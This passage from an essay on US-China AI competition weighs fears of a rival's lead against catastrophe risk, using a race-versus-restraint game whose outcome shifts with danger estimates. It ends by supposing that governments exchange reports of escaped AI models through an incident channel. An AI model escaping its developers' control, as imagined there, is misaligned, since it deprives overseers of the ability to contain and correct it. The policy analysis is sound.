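On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that called for a slowdown to make AI safer and warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world" (quoted in Lim and Kok). Unlike Trump, Amodei thinks the danger of AI justifies slowing down. This makes him a harder case for the common-ground claim, because someone can accept nearly everything its supporters say about catastrophe and still fear the state those supporters want to cooperate with.

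People fear a Chinese lead in AI because of China's political system and what the Communist Party might do with that lead. Taiwan is a good reason to doubt that the fear is cultural. Most Taiwanese people share a language and many traditions with people on the mainland, and Taiwan already makes most of the world's most advanced chips. American officials worry that China might seize those factories, but few worry that the Taiwanese will use the chips to dominate the world. In the 1980s many Americans also feared that Japan would overtake them in chips, and Washington pressed it into a trade agreement in 1986, but that was a fear of losing markets to an ally.

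Yet the fear of losing the race is also partly ethical. A one-party state with the best AI could watch its citizens more closely and might export the same methods, and people who fear this object to how it would treat human beings. Chinese leaders may likewise fear that an American government with overwhelming AI would undermine their rule in the name of freedom, which they would regard as a disaster for the country as well as for themselves. Each side's ethics therefore affects how bad it thinks losing the race would be, even when both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. The obstacle is political rather than cultural in origin, but negotiators cannot remove the ethical disagreement by leaving ethics off the agenda.

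### A race between two states

A simple game shows how much depends on values and how much on estimates of the danger. Two states each choose whether to race ahead with AI or to show restraint. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A state that races alone gains 30, and its rival loses 30. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each result below adds the expected loss from catastrophe to the gain or loss from the race.

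| | Lower estimate of the danger | Higher estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 40% risk: −40 each | 90% risk: −90 each |
| Only one races | 20% risk: 30 − 20 = 10 for the racer, −30 − 20 = −50 for the other | 70% risk: 30 − 70 = −40 for the racer, −30 − 70 = −100 for the other |
| Neither races | 2% risk: −2 each | 2% risk: −2 each |

With the lower estimate, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 10 by racing and −2 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets −40 by racing and −50 by holding back. Both therefore race and get −40, although each would get −2 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a sincere promise does not solve it, because each state would do better by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

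With the higher estimate, a state still does better to race if its rival races (−90 against −100), but it does better to hold back if its rival holds back (−2 against −40). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each state does best by matching the other, so if both race or both hold back, neither gains by changing course alone. Holding back is the better choice for a state that thinks the chance of its rival holding back is about 21% or more.

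The values are identical in both columns, and only the states' beliefs about how dangerous the race is differ. With these payoffs, mutual restraint becomes stable when the risk from a single racer passes 32%. The median estimates in Katja Grace's 2023 survey of researchers were far below that, though she did not ask about this exact situation. Different values could also change the threshold. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 and the race was worth as much as before, a risk of just over 5% from a single racer would be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

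The two governments may use different columns because they estimate the danger differently. If China accepts the higher estimate and the United States the lower one, the United States will race whatever China does. China can predict this, and it will race too, because −90 is better than −100. One government's doubt about the danger is therefore enough to make another government race, even if the second takes the danger seriously.

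Fear of the rival's government instead raises how sure a state must be that the rival is holding back. Under the higher estimate, if a state loses 60 instead of 30 when it lets the rival race alone, holding back is still better as long as the rival does the same, because that comparison is unchanged. But being wrong about the rival is now much worse, so the state needs to be about 51% sure that the rival is holding back, instead of 21%. If it takes almost literally Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter, and considers a rival's lead as bad as a catastrophe, it needs to be about 68% sure. So even a government with a very low opinion of its rival could agree to hold back, but it would want far better evidence that the rival was holding back too. The 2026 agreements provide no way to get such evidence.

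The incident channel might do more to change the estimates. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without reports there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks are developing. A government that had to tell its rival about ten escaped models in a year, and heard about ten more from that rival, might find the lower estimate harder to believe.
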